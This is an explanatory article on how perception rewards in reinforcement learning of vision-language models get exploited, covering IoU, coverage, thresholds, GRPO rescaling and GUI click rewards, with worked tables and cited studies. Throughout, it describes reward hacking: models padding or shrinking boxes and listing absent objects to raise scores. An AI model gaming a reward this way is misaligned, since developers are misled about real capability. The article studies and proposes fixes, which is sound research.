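# How perception rewards are exploited in reinforcement learning of vision-language models

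## How a vision metric becomes a training reward

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Asked where the dog is in a photograph, it can reply with the coordinates of a box around the dog. Developers train these models largely to imitate example answers. Many now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to one question, a program scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For questions about where things are or how many there are, the score is called a perception reward. It usually comes from a standard computer vision metric that compares the answer with the ground truth, meaning the human or synthetic annotation that marks the correct boxes, points or counts.

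A perception reward can rise even when the model's perception does not improve. Some scoring rules give more credit for listing every object the prompt mentions than for carefully listing the objects in the picture, so a model in training can learn to produce the longer list. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward exploitation.

Rewards computed by fixed rules spread from mathematics and programming to vision in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used them to train a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models, which are networks that predict how good an answer is, because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3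 Technical Report* (2024) had called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

Computer vision already had scoring rules and annotated datasets, so Liu, Sun and colleagues could compute rewards "at a negligible cost" in *Visual-RFT*. With around 100 training images, their method raised accuracy in fine-grained image classification, such as telling similar species apart, by 24.3%, while imitation training lowered it by 4.3%. Larger projects then used rule-based rewards too. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists them for locating objects, locating items on computer screens, and counting. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) warns that a coarse or incomplete reward can lead a model to shortcuts, and recommends unit tests for the reward code of each domain.

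### From image to parsed boxes

In this example, an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels shows a cup of 100 by 100 pixels near the top left and a dog of 400 by 400 pixels at the lower right. The prompt lists five categories (cup, dog, cat, car and kite), and the model must output a labelled box around every instance. Each box is written as its left, top, right and bottom edges, so the cup's true box is (100, 100, 200, 200) and the dog's is (500, 500, 900, 900). The image contains no cat, car or kite.

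The model being trained, called the policy, receives the image and the prompt and samples a group of answers, commonly eight, though DeepSeek used sixteen. The answers differ because sampling is random. Each one is plain text, usually some reasoning followed by a list of labels and coordinates.

A parser now has to find the boxes in that text. *GuirlVG* (2025), a paper on locating items on screens, includes its full parser. One text pattern finds the part of the response between the answer tags, and a second finds four whole numbers in brackets. The reward is 1 if the resulting box overlaps the true one by more than a set amount, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the answer does not affect the reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) see a general weakness in checking only the final answer, which is objective but narrow and rewards a correct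 guess as much as a careful look.

Most projects add a format reward, which gives credit for any answer the parser can read, whatever its content. Its weight varies; *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), for example, multiplies it by 0.1 and gives the box reward full weight. The parser needs as much care as the metric. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) points out that a box has negative area if its right edge lies to the left of its left edge, and that a careless formula then returns a meaningless reward.

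### Scoring one box, and scoring a list

The usual measure for a single box is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

It runs from 0, for boxes that do not overlap, to 1, for identical ones. Coverage is a laxer measure. It divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone, so a predicted box loses nothing by being too large. The scene gives these values:

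| Object | Predicted box | IoU | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cup | 20 pixels too far right | 8,000 ÷ 12,000 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cup | 20-pixel margin on every side | 10,000 ÷ 19,600 = 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 20 pixels too far right | 152,000 ÷ 168,000 = 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Dog | 20-pixel margin on every side | 160,000 ÷ 193,600 = 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Cup | the whole image | 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 | 1.00 |

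A 20-pixel error in a predicted box can lower the score by a third for a small cup but by only a tenth for a large dog. A box around the whole image gets a coverage score of 1, even though it doesn't show where the object is.

IoU is a convenient reward because it gives partial credit. One of Verma's runs used the RefCOCO dataset, where a phrase such as "the red cup on the left" picks out one object. Mean IoU rose from 0.321 to a peak of 0.881 at step 44, then fell to 0.790 by step 84. Verma considers IoU hard to game because a policy cannot raise its overlap with the true box without locating the object better. Even if that holds for one phrase and one box, it does not carry over to the five-category prompt. The answer there is a list, so whoever designs the reward must also decide which predicted box belongs to which object and how much to penalize missing or surplus boxes.

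Matching settles the first of these. It pairs predicted boxes with true boxes, each used at most once. *Artemis* (2025) relies on the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall pairing. *TARS* (2026), a method for training on few images, considers only pairs with the same label and takes them greedily, highest IoU first. Detection metrics then usually apply a threshold, often an IoU of 0.5. A predicted box that matches an object above the threshold is a true positive, a predicted box without a match is a false positive, and an object without a match is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

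precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose an image contains a dog and a cup, and a model's answer boxes the dog exactly, places the cup's box 20 pixels too far right, and adds a box for a car that is not there. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the answer has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. At a threshold of 0.75, the cup's box no longer counts as a match, so the same answer has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2.

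The reward in *TARS* needs no threshold. It is the total IoU of the matched pairs divided by the number of predicted or true boxes, whichever is larger. The answer with the imaginary car earns (1 + 0.67) ÷ 3 = 0.56, and without the car it would earn 0.83. Other projects use different rewards for different tasks. *Youtu-VL* (2026) gives a single box full credit if its IoU is at least 0.5, scores detection with mean average precision (a summary of precision and recall over a ranked list) and scores large counts by relative error.

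### From scores to an update

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, turns the rewards into a change of the model. It compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. A clipping rule limits the size of each change. Many runs also add a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in the single-object training in *VLM-R1*. The same advantage applies to every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer, so GRPO cannot distinguish the words that led to the reward from the rest.

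This matters as soon as one style of answer has a small edge. Imagine a prompt that asks only for the cup, and a leftover line of code that adds 0.02 to any answer that opens with a sentence of description. Nobody wants the bonus and nobody remembers it. The policy samples four answers:

| Answer | Opening sentence | IoU | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.09 |
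| B | no | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.90 |
| C | yes | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| D | yes | 0.80 | 0.82 | +1.09 |

The mean reward is 0.71 and the standard deviation is about 0.10. Answers with better boxes get higher advantages, as they should. But the two answers with an opening sentence have an average advantage of +0.10, and the two without have −0.10. The push towards the opening sentence has the same sign in every group, so it adds up over many groups while luck with the boxes averages out.

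Later in training, the policy finds the cup reliably, and all four boxes score 0.80. The rewards are now 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.82, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Two failures and two perfect answers would have produced the same advantages. The same bonus now has ten times as much effect on the advantages as it did before.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this effect "illusory advantage" in image generation and attributes reward hacking there to it. Its maximum size depends on the kind of reward. For groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the division changes the scale by a factor of at most 1.51 from one mixed group to another. With fractional rewards, one vote out of forty can earn the same advantage as all forty, though the paper treats this as a worst case. Box rewards are fractional,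 and the gaps between them are often small. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) observes that dozens or even hundreds of different boxes can have nearly the same IoU, and that loose annotation standards make the best box harder to distinguish from its neighbours.

Some variants of GRPO drop the division. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that one of them, Dr. GRPO, uses only the reward minus the mean. In the example, the opening sentence would then have an average advantage of +0.01 in both groups. Dropping the division removes the amplification but leaves the direction unchanged. A bonus disappears completely only if every answer in the group receives it, because it then raises the mean by the same amount. This happens to a format reward once every answer is readable.

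### Why a flaw that ranking tolerates matters in training

A metric with this kind of quirk can remain useful for years for ranking finished detectors. Most developers did not build their detectors around the quirk, so it changes few scores by much and the ranking holds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which a score exceeds true quality by the same constant for every output. Such a score is inaccurate but still ranks every output correctly. Optimizing it does no harm, because the harm comes from errors that favour some answers over others.

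Training makes answers that the metric scores too highly more common. Suppose that one in a hundred answers from the starting policy has a feature that the metric overrates. This hardly affects a benchmark score. But in training with groups of eight answers per prompt, about 77 in every thousand groups contain at least one such answer (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077). Other things being equal, the feature raises the answer's advantage within its group, so the updated policy produces such answers slightly more often, and more of the next groups contain them. This requires no intent or knowledge of the metric on the model's part. Wahi saw a similar result when the search ran over prompts instead of model weights. One prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

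How fast this happens depends on how often the feature appears at the start of training and how much it adds to the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward programs, cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which the loss of accuracy followed the product of those two quantities.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation means raising the reward without doing the intended task better, or while doing it worse. Most formal definitions are narrower. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) require that optimizing the stand-in reward leads to poor performance on the true one. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they prove that over all possible policies this almost never holds, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward. *Correlated Proxies*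 (2024) defines hacking as occurring when the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from.

That standard misses too many exploits of perception rewards. A single run can teach a model both to draw better boxes and to pad its lists, and the trained model may still outperform the starting one. Wahi allows for this, noting that an exploit can leave task quality unchanged or be present from the beginning. The wider definition is harder to apply because it requires a judgement about what the intended task was, and because three other problems can look like exploitation on a training chart.

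**Noise.** If some annotators draw the cup's box slightly too far left and others slightly too far right, the reward is often wrong, but the policy cannot make the errors fall in its favour. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such random errors mostly slow learning down. For right-or-wrong rewards, a checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves 60% of the signal. One model in their survey reached 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, against 75.85% with clean rewards. In contrast, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" drove accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. These results come from text, and vision-language models vary widely in how much label noise they withstand, but the distinction between random and systematic errors still applies. If every annotator draws boxes too large, a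 policy can learn to do the same.

Recall and precision are both legitimate metrics, and a policy can trade one for the other. If it starts to report faint shapes as kites, it will find more of the real kites but also raise more false alarms, so recall rises and precision falls. A team searching aerial photographs might want exactly that. A policy that reports a kite in every image is different, because its boxes no longer depend on what the image shows. Some policies fall between these two cases, and a single score rarely shows which one a model is closer to.

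**Failure to learn.** If all four answers miss the cup, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick give the probability that all answers in a group get the same reward, which is about 66% for eight answers that each have a 5% chance of success. Badly combined rewards can also stall a run. *Iterative Visual Thinking* reports that a reward with six components and fifteen adjustable parameters made training unstable, partly because the components cancelled each other out, and that switching to a plain IoU term with a small format term fixed the problem. These failures are easy to notice because the reward is flat or erratic, whereas an exploited reward can rise smoothly, just as it can when the model is learning to see.

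## Overlap rewards and oversized boxes

A policy that is uncertain about an object's location can raise its average IoU by drawing a larger box, without becoming any more certain. This is an exception to Verma's view that IoU is hard to game.

Oversized boxes do lower IoU. If a predicted box contains the whole target and has k times its area, the intersection is the target and the union is the predicted box, so IoU is 1/k. A box around the whole image scores the target's share of the image, which is 0.01 for the cup and 0.16 for the dog. But a box that is too large loses less than one that is too small by the same margin, so when the edges are uncertain, it is safer to err outwards. A box with a 20-pixel margin around the cup scores 0.51, while a box whose edges all lie 20 pixels inside the cup scores 0.36 (3,600 ÷ 10,000).

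### Why padding pays when placement is uncertain

The calculation below follows from the definition of IoU alone and does not come from a training run. Take a square target with sides of length 1. The policy's box is off-centre by d on both axes, in a direction the policy cannot predict. It can keep the box at the true size, pad it to a side of 1 + 2d so that it always contains the target, or shrink it to 1 − 2d so that it always lies inside:

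same size: IoU = (1 − d)² ÷ (2 − (1 − d)²)

padded: IoU = 1 ÷ (1 + 2d)²

shrunk: IoU = (1 − 2d)²

| Offset d | For the cup | Same size | Padded | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 pixels | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 10 pixels | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 20 pixels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 30 pixels | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The padded box scores higher in every row, and its lead grows with the offset. However, the table covers only boxes that are off by the full d. When the centre is exactly right, the padded cup box scores 0.51, while a box of the true size scores 1. If some answers are exactly right and the rest are 20 pixels off on both axes, padding by 20 pixels raises the average score only when more than about 93% of the answers are off. A policy that usually finds the cup does better with a tight box or very little padding.

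*Center-Aware Detection with Swin-based Co-DETR Framework for Cervical Cytology* (2026) describes a cell detector that deliberately oversizes its boxes. The true boxes are all 100 pixels wide, but the detector's centres are typically off by 1 to 1.5 pixels, so its developers set every predicted box to 101.5 pixels to maximize expected IoU. At an offset of 1.5 pixels on both axes, this raises IoU from 0.9422 to 0.9425. Plain IoU therefore rewards a competent policy very little for padding its boxes. A weak policy can gain more from padding, and *GUI-G1* found that predicted boxes grew under an IoU reward in tasks on computer screens.

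### What a threshold does to the cost

When a reward pays 1 above an IoU threshold and 0 below it, padding costs nothing until the box fails the test. A threshold of 0.3 accepts a containing box 3.3 times too large, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts one twice too large. For the cup, the largest containing box that still passes also tolerates a larger placement error than a box of the true size:

| Threshold | Largest containing box | Error tolerated at true size | Error tolerated by the largest box |
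|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 183 × 183 pixels | 32 pixels | 41 pixels |
| 0.5 | 141 × 141 pixels | 18 pixels | 21 pixels |
| 0.7 | 120 × 120 pixels | 9 pixels | 10 pixels |

The errors are again equal on both axes. A lax threshold leaves more room for padding and also offers more in return for it.

*OPERA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these three thresholds in training. Its system finds an object in a video from a text or speech description, sometimes with a sound or a reference picture. The trained model draws boxes on one frame, and a separate segmentation model, SAM 2, turns them into a pixel mask and carries it through the other frames. The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to the boxes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall at the chosen threshold, and 0.2 to format. Each run lasted 4,000 steps. The segmentation score, out of 100, averages how well the masks match the true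 regions and their outlines on 6,791 test samples.

| Threshold | Training reward | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | settles near 0.75 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | rises from 0.48 to 0.80 | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | stays near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps | 21.0 |

The first two runs earned similar rewards, yet one model segments half as well as the other. Ni and colleagues call the run at 0.3 reward hacking and attribute it to oversized boxes that the lenient threshold accepts. The run at 0.7 failed differently. An answer with perfect format but no acceptable box earns exactly 0.20, so for 1,500 steps the policy earned little beyond format credit.

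The hacking explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not settle it. The comparison includes no box sizes, so nobody has shown that the boxes grew. Any box that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.3, so the model from the 0.5 run would have earned at least 0.80 under the 0.3 reward, but the 0.3 run reached only 0.75. A loophole alone does not explain that shortfall. Both failed runs also scored below the 37.9 that the paper reports for the model without reinforcement learning, which would count as hacking even on the narrow definitions, at least for the run at 0.3. But the paper reports the same 37.9 for a version with other parts of the system switched off, so the comparison may not be fair.

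A second set of runs kept the threshold at 0.5 and varied the weight of the format reward. Half of that reward is for a complete block of reasoning and half for a readable list of boxes.

| Weight of boxes | Weight of format | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 53.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 25.0 |

A small format reward helped, but a large one did great damage. Ni and colleagues attribute the damage to a weak box signal, which lets the model collect the format credit with inaccurate boxes. But once every answer in a group earns the format credit, it cancels out, and GRPO's rescaling restores the box reward to full strength whatever its weight. A heavy format weight can therefore mislead the policy only while some answers still break the format, because correctly formatted answers with bad boxes can then outrank badly formatted ones with good boxes.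 The paper does not report how long that phase lasted.

One remedy for a reward that depends only on an IoU threshold is to add a term that varies above and below it. *GRASP* (2025), a system for segmenting overhead imagery, gives a reward of 1 for an IoU above 0.5 and adds a soft reward for how closely the box's centre, width and height match the true ones. A padded box has the wrong width and height, so it loses some of the soft reward even when its IoU is above 0.5.

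*EGM* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the IoU with a pass-or-fail score that has its threshold at 0.5. Under this reward, the padded cup box scores 0.76, a misplaced box of the true size scores 0.24, and an exact box scores 1. The jump at the threshold favors padding when a policy often misses, but a tighter box can still score higher. Training, which also included an imitation stage, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the RefCOCO benchmarks from 87.8 to 91.4. The abstract calls this figure IoU, but it is the percentage of boxes with an IoU above 0.5. Like the pass-or-fail part of the reward, it ignores how far a box is above or below the threshold, so it cannot show whether the boxes became tighter or looser. Other projects raise the threshold during training.

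### When only coverage counts

Coverage does not penalize box size, so a box around the whole image maximizes it. It should be the reward most likely to produce giant boxes. Some rewards for cropping images have the same weakness.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, trained a model with such a reward. It looks for medical scans that someone has altered with an image editor, for example by adding or erasing a tumour. It first draws a box around the suspicious area, then gives its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers chose coverage over IoU because they wanted the reasoning to start from the right region and did not need exact edges. For forged scans with a correct verdict, the box reward is

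0.25 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (coverage − 0.5)))

This curve is nearly flat at both ends. The reward is 0.125 at a coverage of 0.5, 0.238 at 0.8 and 0.248 for a box around the whole scan.

Chen and colleagues checked for this problem by auditing the boxes on about 20,000 forged test scans. The mean IoU was 0.32, the median was 0.25, and 27% of the boxes scored above 0.5. The altered areas cover on average 4% to 6% of the image, depending on the type of scan, so the policy had clearly not collapsed to whole-image boxes, which would have scored around 0.05. But a box that contained the altered area and was four times its size would also score 0.25, and they do not report box areas or coverage, which would distinguish oversized boxes from misplaced ones.

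A comparison elsewhere in the paper is more reassuring, because the boxes were already coarse after imitation training and the coverage-based box reward hardly changed them. Mean IoU was 0.30 after imitation training alone, 0.29 after reinforcement learning without the box reward, and 0.31 with it.

The small size of the box reward probably doesn't explain why the policy did not take the free reward. A correct verdict earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 4, while the box earns at most 0.25, so the box reward hardly matters in a group with mixed verdicts. But the model was already right about 98% of the time after imitation training, so in most groups every verdict was probably correct. The verdict reward then cancels out, and rescaling magnifies even small differences in the box reward. The flat top of the curve therefore offers little protection either.

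The length of the run and its starting point are more convincing reasons. The model had already trained by imitation for ten passes over 50,000 scans, with true boxes for the forged ones. Reinforcement learning then made one pass over 10,000 scans at a hundredth of the learning rate. The policy probably sampled very few giant boxes, and training cannot reinforce answers that never appear. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations. Chen and colleagues conclude that hacking "does not dominate in our current setting", which is fair for that setting, but a longer run might end differently.

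### Repairing the formula

Chen and colleagues suggest adding an area penalty to the coverage reward. A simple version would be

reward = coverage − λ × (predicted area ÷ true area)

Adding a strip to the box increases coverage only if the strip lies on the object, but it always incurs a penalty of λ times the strip's area relative to the object's. Adding it therefore raises the expected reward only if the probability that it lies on the object exceeds λ. At λ = 0.5, the reward favors neither oversized nor undersized boxes. If the penalty measured area as a share of the image instead, it would discourage oversized boxes much less for small objects than for large ones. Padding the cup's box by 20 pixels adds less than 1% of the image, so even a large λ would barely lower the reward.

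Generalized IoU, or GIoU, looks like a size penalty but does not work as one. It subtracts the empty space in the smallest box C that encloses both the predicted and the true box:

GIoU = IoU − (area of C − combined area of both boxes) ÷ area of C

GIoU gives feedback even when the boxes do not overlap, where IoU is 0 however far apart they are. *Start Small, Think Big* (2025) uses it for this reason as a GRPO reward for locating objects, shifted from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 2. However, GIoU makes padding slightly more attractive than plain IoU does. If the predicted box contains the true one, C is the predicted box and the penalty vanishes, as *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) pointed out for ordinary detectors, where GIoU was a training loss. The padded cup box therefore scores 0.51 under both measures, while a box of the true size that is 20 pixels off drops from 0.47 under IoU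 to 0.42 under GIoU.

GIoU can also reward enlarging the predicted box when it doesn't overlap the target. A box of the cup's size, placed 100 pixels to the right of the cup, has a GIoU of −0.33. Sliding the box left until it touches the cup raises the score to 0, but so does stretching its left edge to the same point. *Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection* (2024) lists this stretching among the known problems of GIoU as a loss. The problem may be milder in reinforcement learning, because a language model samples a whole new box each time instead of moving the edges in small steps as a detector does.

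A third approach applies a convex function to IoU, so that going from 0.8 to 0.9 earns more than going from 0.4 to 0.5. *Alpha-IoU* (2021) built detector losses from powers of IoU, and the released code of Perception-R1, an early project in reinforcement learning for perception, squares it. *OmniVL-Guard* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses e^(3 × IoU) to locate forged parts of images. If four answers have IoUs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, their advantages under plain IoU are −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52. Under the exponential they are −0.99, −0.59, −0.06 and +1.64, so training now discourages the third answer and reinforces the best one more strongly.

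A convex mapping cannot change which of two boxes scores higher, so a padded box still scores higher than a tight one that is certain to be 20 pixels off. It does make an occasional perfect box worth more, which favours trying a tight box over padding. In *OmniVL-Guard*, adding exponential rewards for the location tasks raised the mean IoU for images from 51.2 to 53.2. The best exponent was 3, and steeper curves did worse, which the researchers attributed to amplified noise. They designed the mapping to stop easy tasks from dominating hard ones. Their IoU scores do not show whether the boxes became tighter or just better placed.

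Strict-IoU bonuses do something similar in steps. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu et al., 2026) adds 1 point to the reward at an IoU of 0.5, 2 more at 0.9 and another 4 at 0.95, alongside the IoU itself and a term for the accuracy of each coordinate. *GroundAnything* (2026) bases 30% of its box reward on strict localization and 70% on the completeness of the set of boxes.

The next table compares these formulas on the cup. Each answer is either exactly on target or 20 pixels off on both axes. The last column gives the share of misses above which padding the box by 20 pixels raises the average reward.

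| Reward | True size, on target | True size, 20 pixels off | Padded | Padding pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0% |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Half IoU, half pass mark at 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 32% |
| GIoU | 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 84% |
| IoU plus bonuses at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 | 8 | 0.47 | 1.51 | 86% |
| IoU | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 93% |
| IoU squared | 1 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 95% |
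| e^(3 × IoU) | 20.1 | 4.10 | 4.62 | 97% |
| Coverage with area penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 | never |

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the percentages show the direction of the incentive but don't predict what a policy will do. An offset of 20 pixels is also close to the worst case for any reward with a step at 0.5, because the padded box just passes and the tight one just fails. That step is why the bonuses score below plain IoU. Without the bonus at 0.5, their figure would rise from 86% to 99%.

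Zhu and colleagues trained the same model with and without the extra terms and tested it on RefCOCO:

| Training | Mean IoU | Boxes above 0.5 | Boxes above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.4 | 79.0% | 31.7% |
| Then GRPO with IoU reward | 76.1 | 89.0% | 30.3% |
| Then GRPO with full reward | 84.3 | 93.1% | 33.4% |

With the plain IoU reward, many more boxes landed on the right object, but the share that were very precise fell by 1.4 points. Mild padding would produce this pattern, but so would other kinds of imprecision. The drop is also small, about 80 boxes if the test set has 5,657 phrases, as in another of the paper's RefCOCO analyses. The full reward reversed the drop, but no run removes only the bonuses, so the coordinate term may be partly responsible.

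Strict bonuses also work only if the policy can already earn them. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training from a weaker starting model, which had seen 30,000 examples instead of 80,000. Only 5.4% of its boxes had an IoU above 0.95. The full reward raised its share of boxes above 0.5 from 77.9% to 93.0%, matching the stronger model, but raised the share above 0.95 only to 6.5%. The 0.95 threshold is even harder to reach on small objects. For the cup, it allows an error of about 1.3 pixels on each axis, which is more precise than many annotators' boxes. Among the 375 smallest objects in the tests, the full reward raised the share above 0.95 from 1.07% to 1.30%, a gain of about one box.

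## Click rewards on computer screens

An agent that operates a computer from screenshots has to turn an instruction such as "open the print settings" into a position on the screen. Researchers call this step GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. The model answers with a point to click, or with a box whose centre serves as the click. Most of the experiments below use one of three benchmarks. ScreenSpot covers phones, desktops and websites, ScreenSpot-v2 is a corrected version, and ScreenSpot-Pro consists of high-resolution screens from professional software, where the targets are often tiny. All three count a click as correct if it lands inside the target's annotated box.

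The hit reward uses the same rule in training, giving 1 for a click inside the box and 0 for a click outside it. It fits the task better than IoU because a button usually works wherever it is clicked.

### Shrinking and growing boxes

In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on four versions of the reward. They used 900 examples, 300 each from phones, websites and desktop programs. They sampled eight answers per prompt and applied no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The model answered with boxes.

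| Reward | Click accuracy | IoU | Box size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | rises | falls later in training | shrinks |
| IoU | falls | rises | grows |
| Hit and IoU | one of the two rewards can dominate | same | same |
| Hit, IoU and a box-size term | improves further | improves further | closer to the true size |

The growth under the IoU reward fits the incentive to pad boxes when placement is uncertain. Padding may also explain why accuracy fell, because the target can be anywhere inside a padded box without changing the IoU. A 300 by 300 pixel box has the same IoU whether the cup is at its centre or in one corner, but if the cup is in a corner, the centre of the box misses it.

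The shrinking is harder to explain, because two boxes with the same centre earn the same hit reward, whatever their size. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to how GRPO selects among sampled answers. They say the smaller boxes in a group tend to capture the core of the target, so they hit more often and training reinforces them.

Geometry supports this, because a box that lies entirely inside the target always has its centre inside too, even if it covers only a corner. A box that extends past the edge can have its centre outside the target and miss. For the cup, (100, 100, 130, 130) hits, while (100, 100, 400, 200) has its centre 50 pixels outside. Among badly drawn boxes, small ones are therefore more likely to hit, so they can receive a positive advantage even though the reward doesn't directly depend on size. The pressure towards small boxes should fade as hits become common. However,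 the paper illustrates the mechanism with two examples and doesn't measure how strongly size and hits were correlated in the sampled groups.

The researchers call both trends reward hacking. That seems right for the IoU reward, because the model became worse at clicking. Whether it is right for the hit reward depends on the intended task. Smaller boxes don't matter if an agent only needs to click, but they would be a problem for a program that crops the element out of the screenshot.

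Their remedy compares the four edges of the predicted box with the true ones. If e₁ to e₄ are the edge errors, as shares of the image's width or height, then

box-size term = 4 ÷ (1/(1 − e₁) + 1/(1 − e₂) + 1/(1 − e₃) + 1/(1 − e₄))

Despite its name, the box-size term does not measure size alone. It gives the same score, 0.98, to a cup box with a 20-pixel margin, a box 20 pixels too small on every side, and a box of the right size that is 20 pixels off on both axes. Their IoU scores are 0.51, 0.36 and 0.47. In the final model, the hit reward had a weight of 1, IoU 0.25 and the box-size term 0.125. With these weights, padding the cup's box by 20 pixels lowers the reward by 0.12 through IoU and by only 0.0025 through the box-size term. The box-size term adds more to IoU when the boxes do not overlap, because it still gives a nearer box more credit than a distant one. This may explain its benefit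 in the experiment.

When the box-size term was used alone, the model stopped producing readable boxes. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the term gives too much credit to poor answers. For the cup, a box around the whole image would score 0.33, although its IoU is only 0.01. But any credit that all answers in a group share cancels out, and if unreadable answers earned 0, the term should have favoured readable ones. Other teams have since trained successfully with rewards that give some credit to every click, so the cause of the collapse remains unclear.

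### Partial credit for near misses

A reward given only for clicks that hit the target provides no learning signal when every sampled click misses. In *UI-AGILE*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that this would have wasted between 19% and 38% of their training examples in the first pass. They therefore cropped the screenshot around the target and let the model try again. Many other teams instead gave near misses a higher reward than distant ones.

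Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, call their method SE-GUI. It gives every click

(1 − d/d_max)²

where d is the distance to the target's centre and d_max is the distance from that centre to the farthest corner of the image. A click inside the box earns 1 more. The released code differs from this formula, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It computes 1 − (d/d_max)², which falls much more slowly near the target.

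*UI-AGILE* also bases its reward on the distance to the centre, but only for clicks inside the box. These earn 1 + e^(−C × d²), where d is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge and C is an adjustable constant. Clicks outside the box earn 0. Lian and colleagues wanted to correct a different weakness, which is that a hit reward gives the same score to a click on the edge of a button as to one in the middle. Adding their reward raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10% on ScreenSpot-Pro but only slightly on ScreenSpot-v2.

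*GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian (bell curve) reward centred on the target, whose horizontal and vertical standard deviations are half the target's width and height. The same error therefore loses less reward on a large panel than on a small icon. A second Gaussian term measures how well the predicted box matches the true one in position and size. For two boxes with the same centre and shape, this term is 2k ÷ (1 + k²), where k is the ratio of their widths. It is 1 when the boxes match and 0.8 when the predicted box is either twice or half as wide as the true one, so the model loses reward for predicting a box that is too large or too small.

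*FDC-Ground*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues, gives a fourth formula. It multiplies 1 − d/D by e^(−0.004 × d), where d is in pixels and D is the image's diagonal, and adds 0.5 for a hit. The next table applies all four formulas to an instruction to click the cup.

| Reward | Cup's centre | 40 pixels right of it (inside) | 60 pixels right of it (outside) | Dog's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
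| Distance inside the box only, C = 1 | 2 | 1.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, position term | 1 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| SE-GUI, as published | 2 | 1.93 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| SE-GUI, as coded | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Exponential distance | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The click reward in SE-GUI's code gives more than half a point for clicking on the dog, which is useless on a screen where the wrong object is another button.

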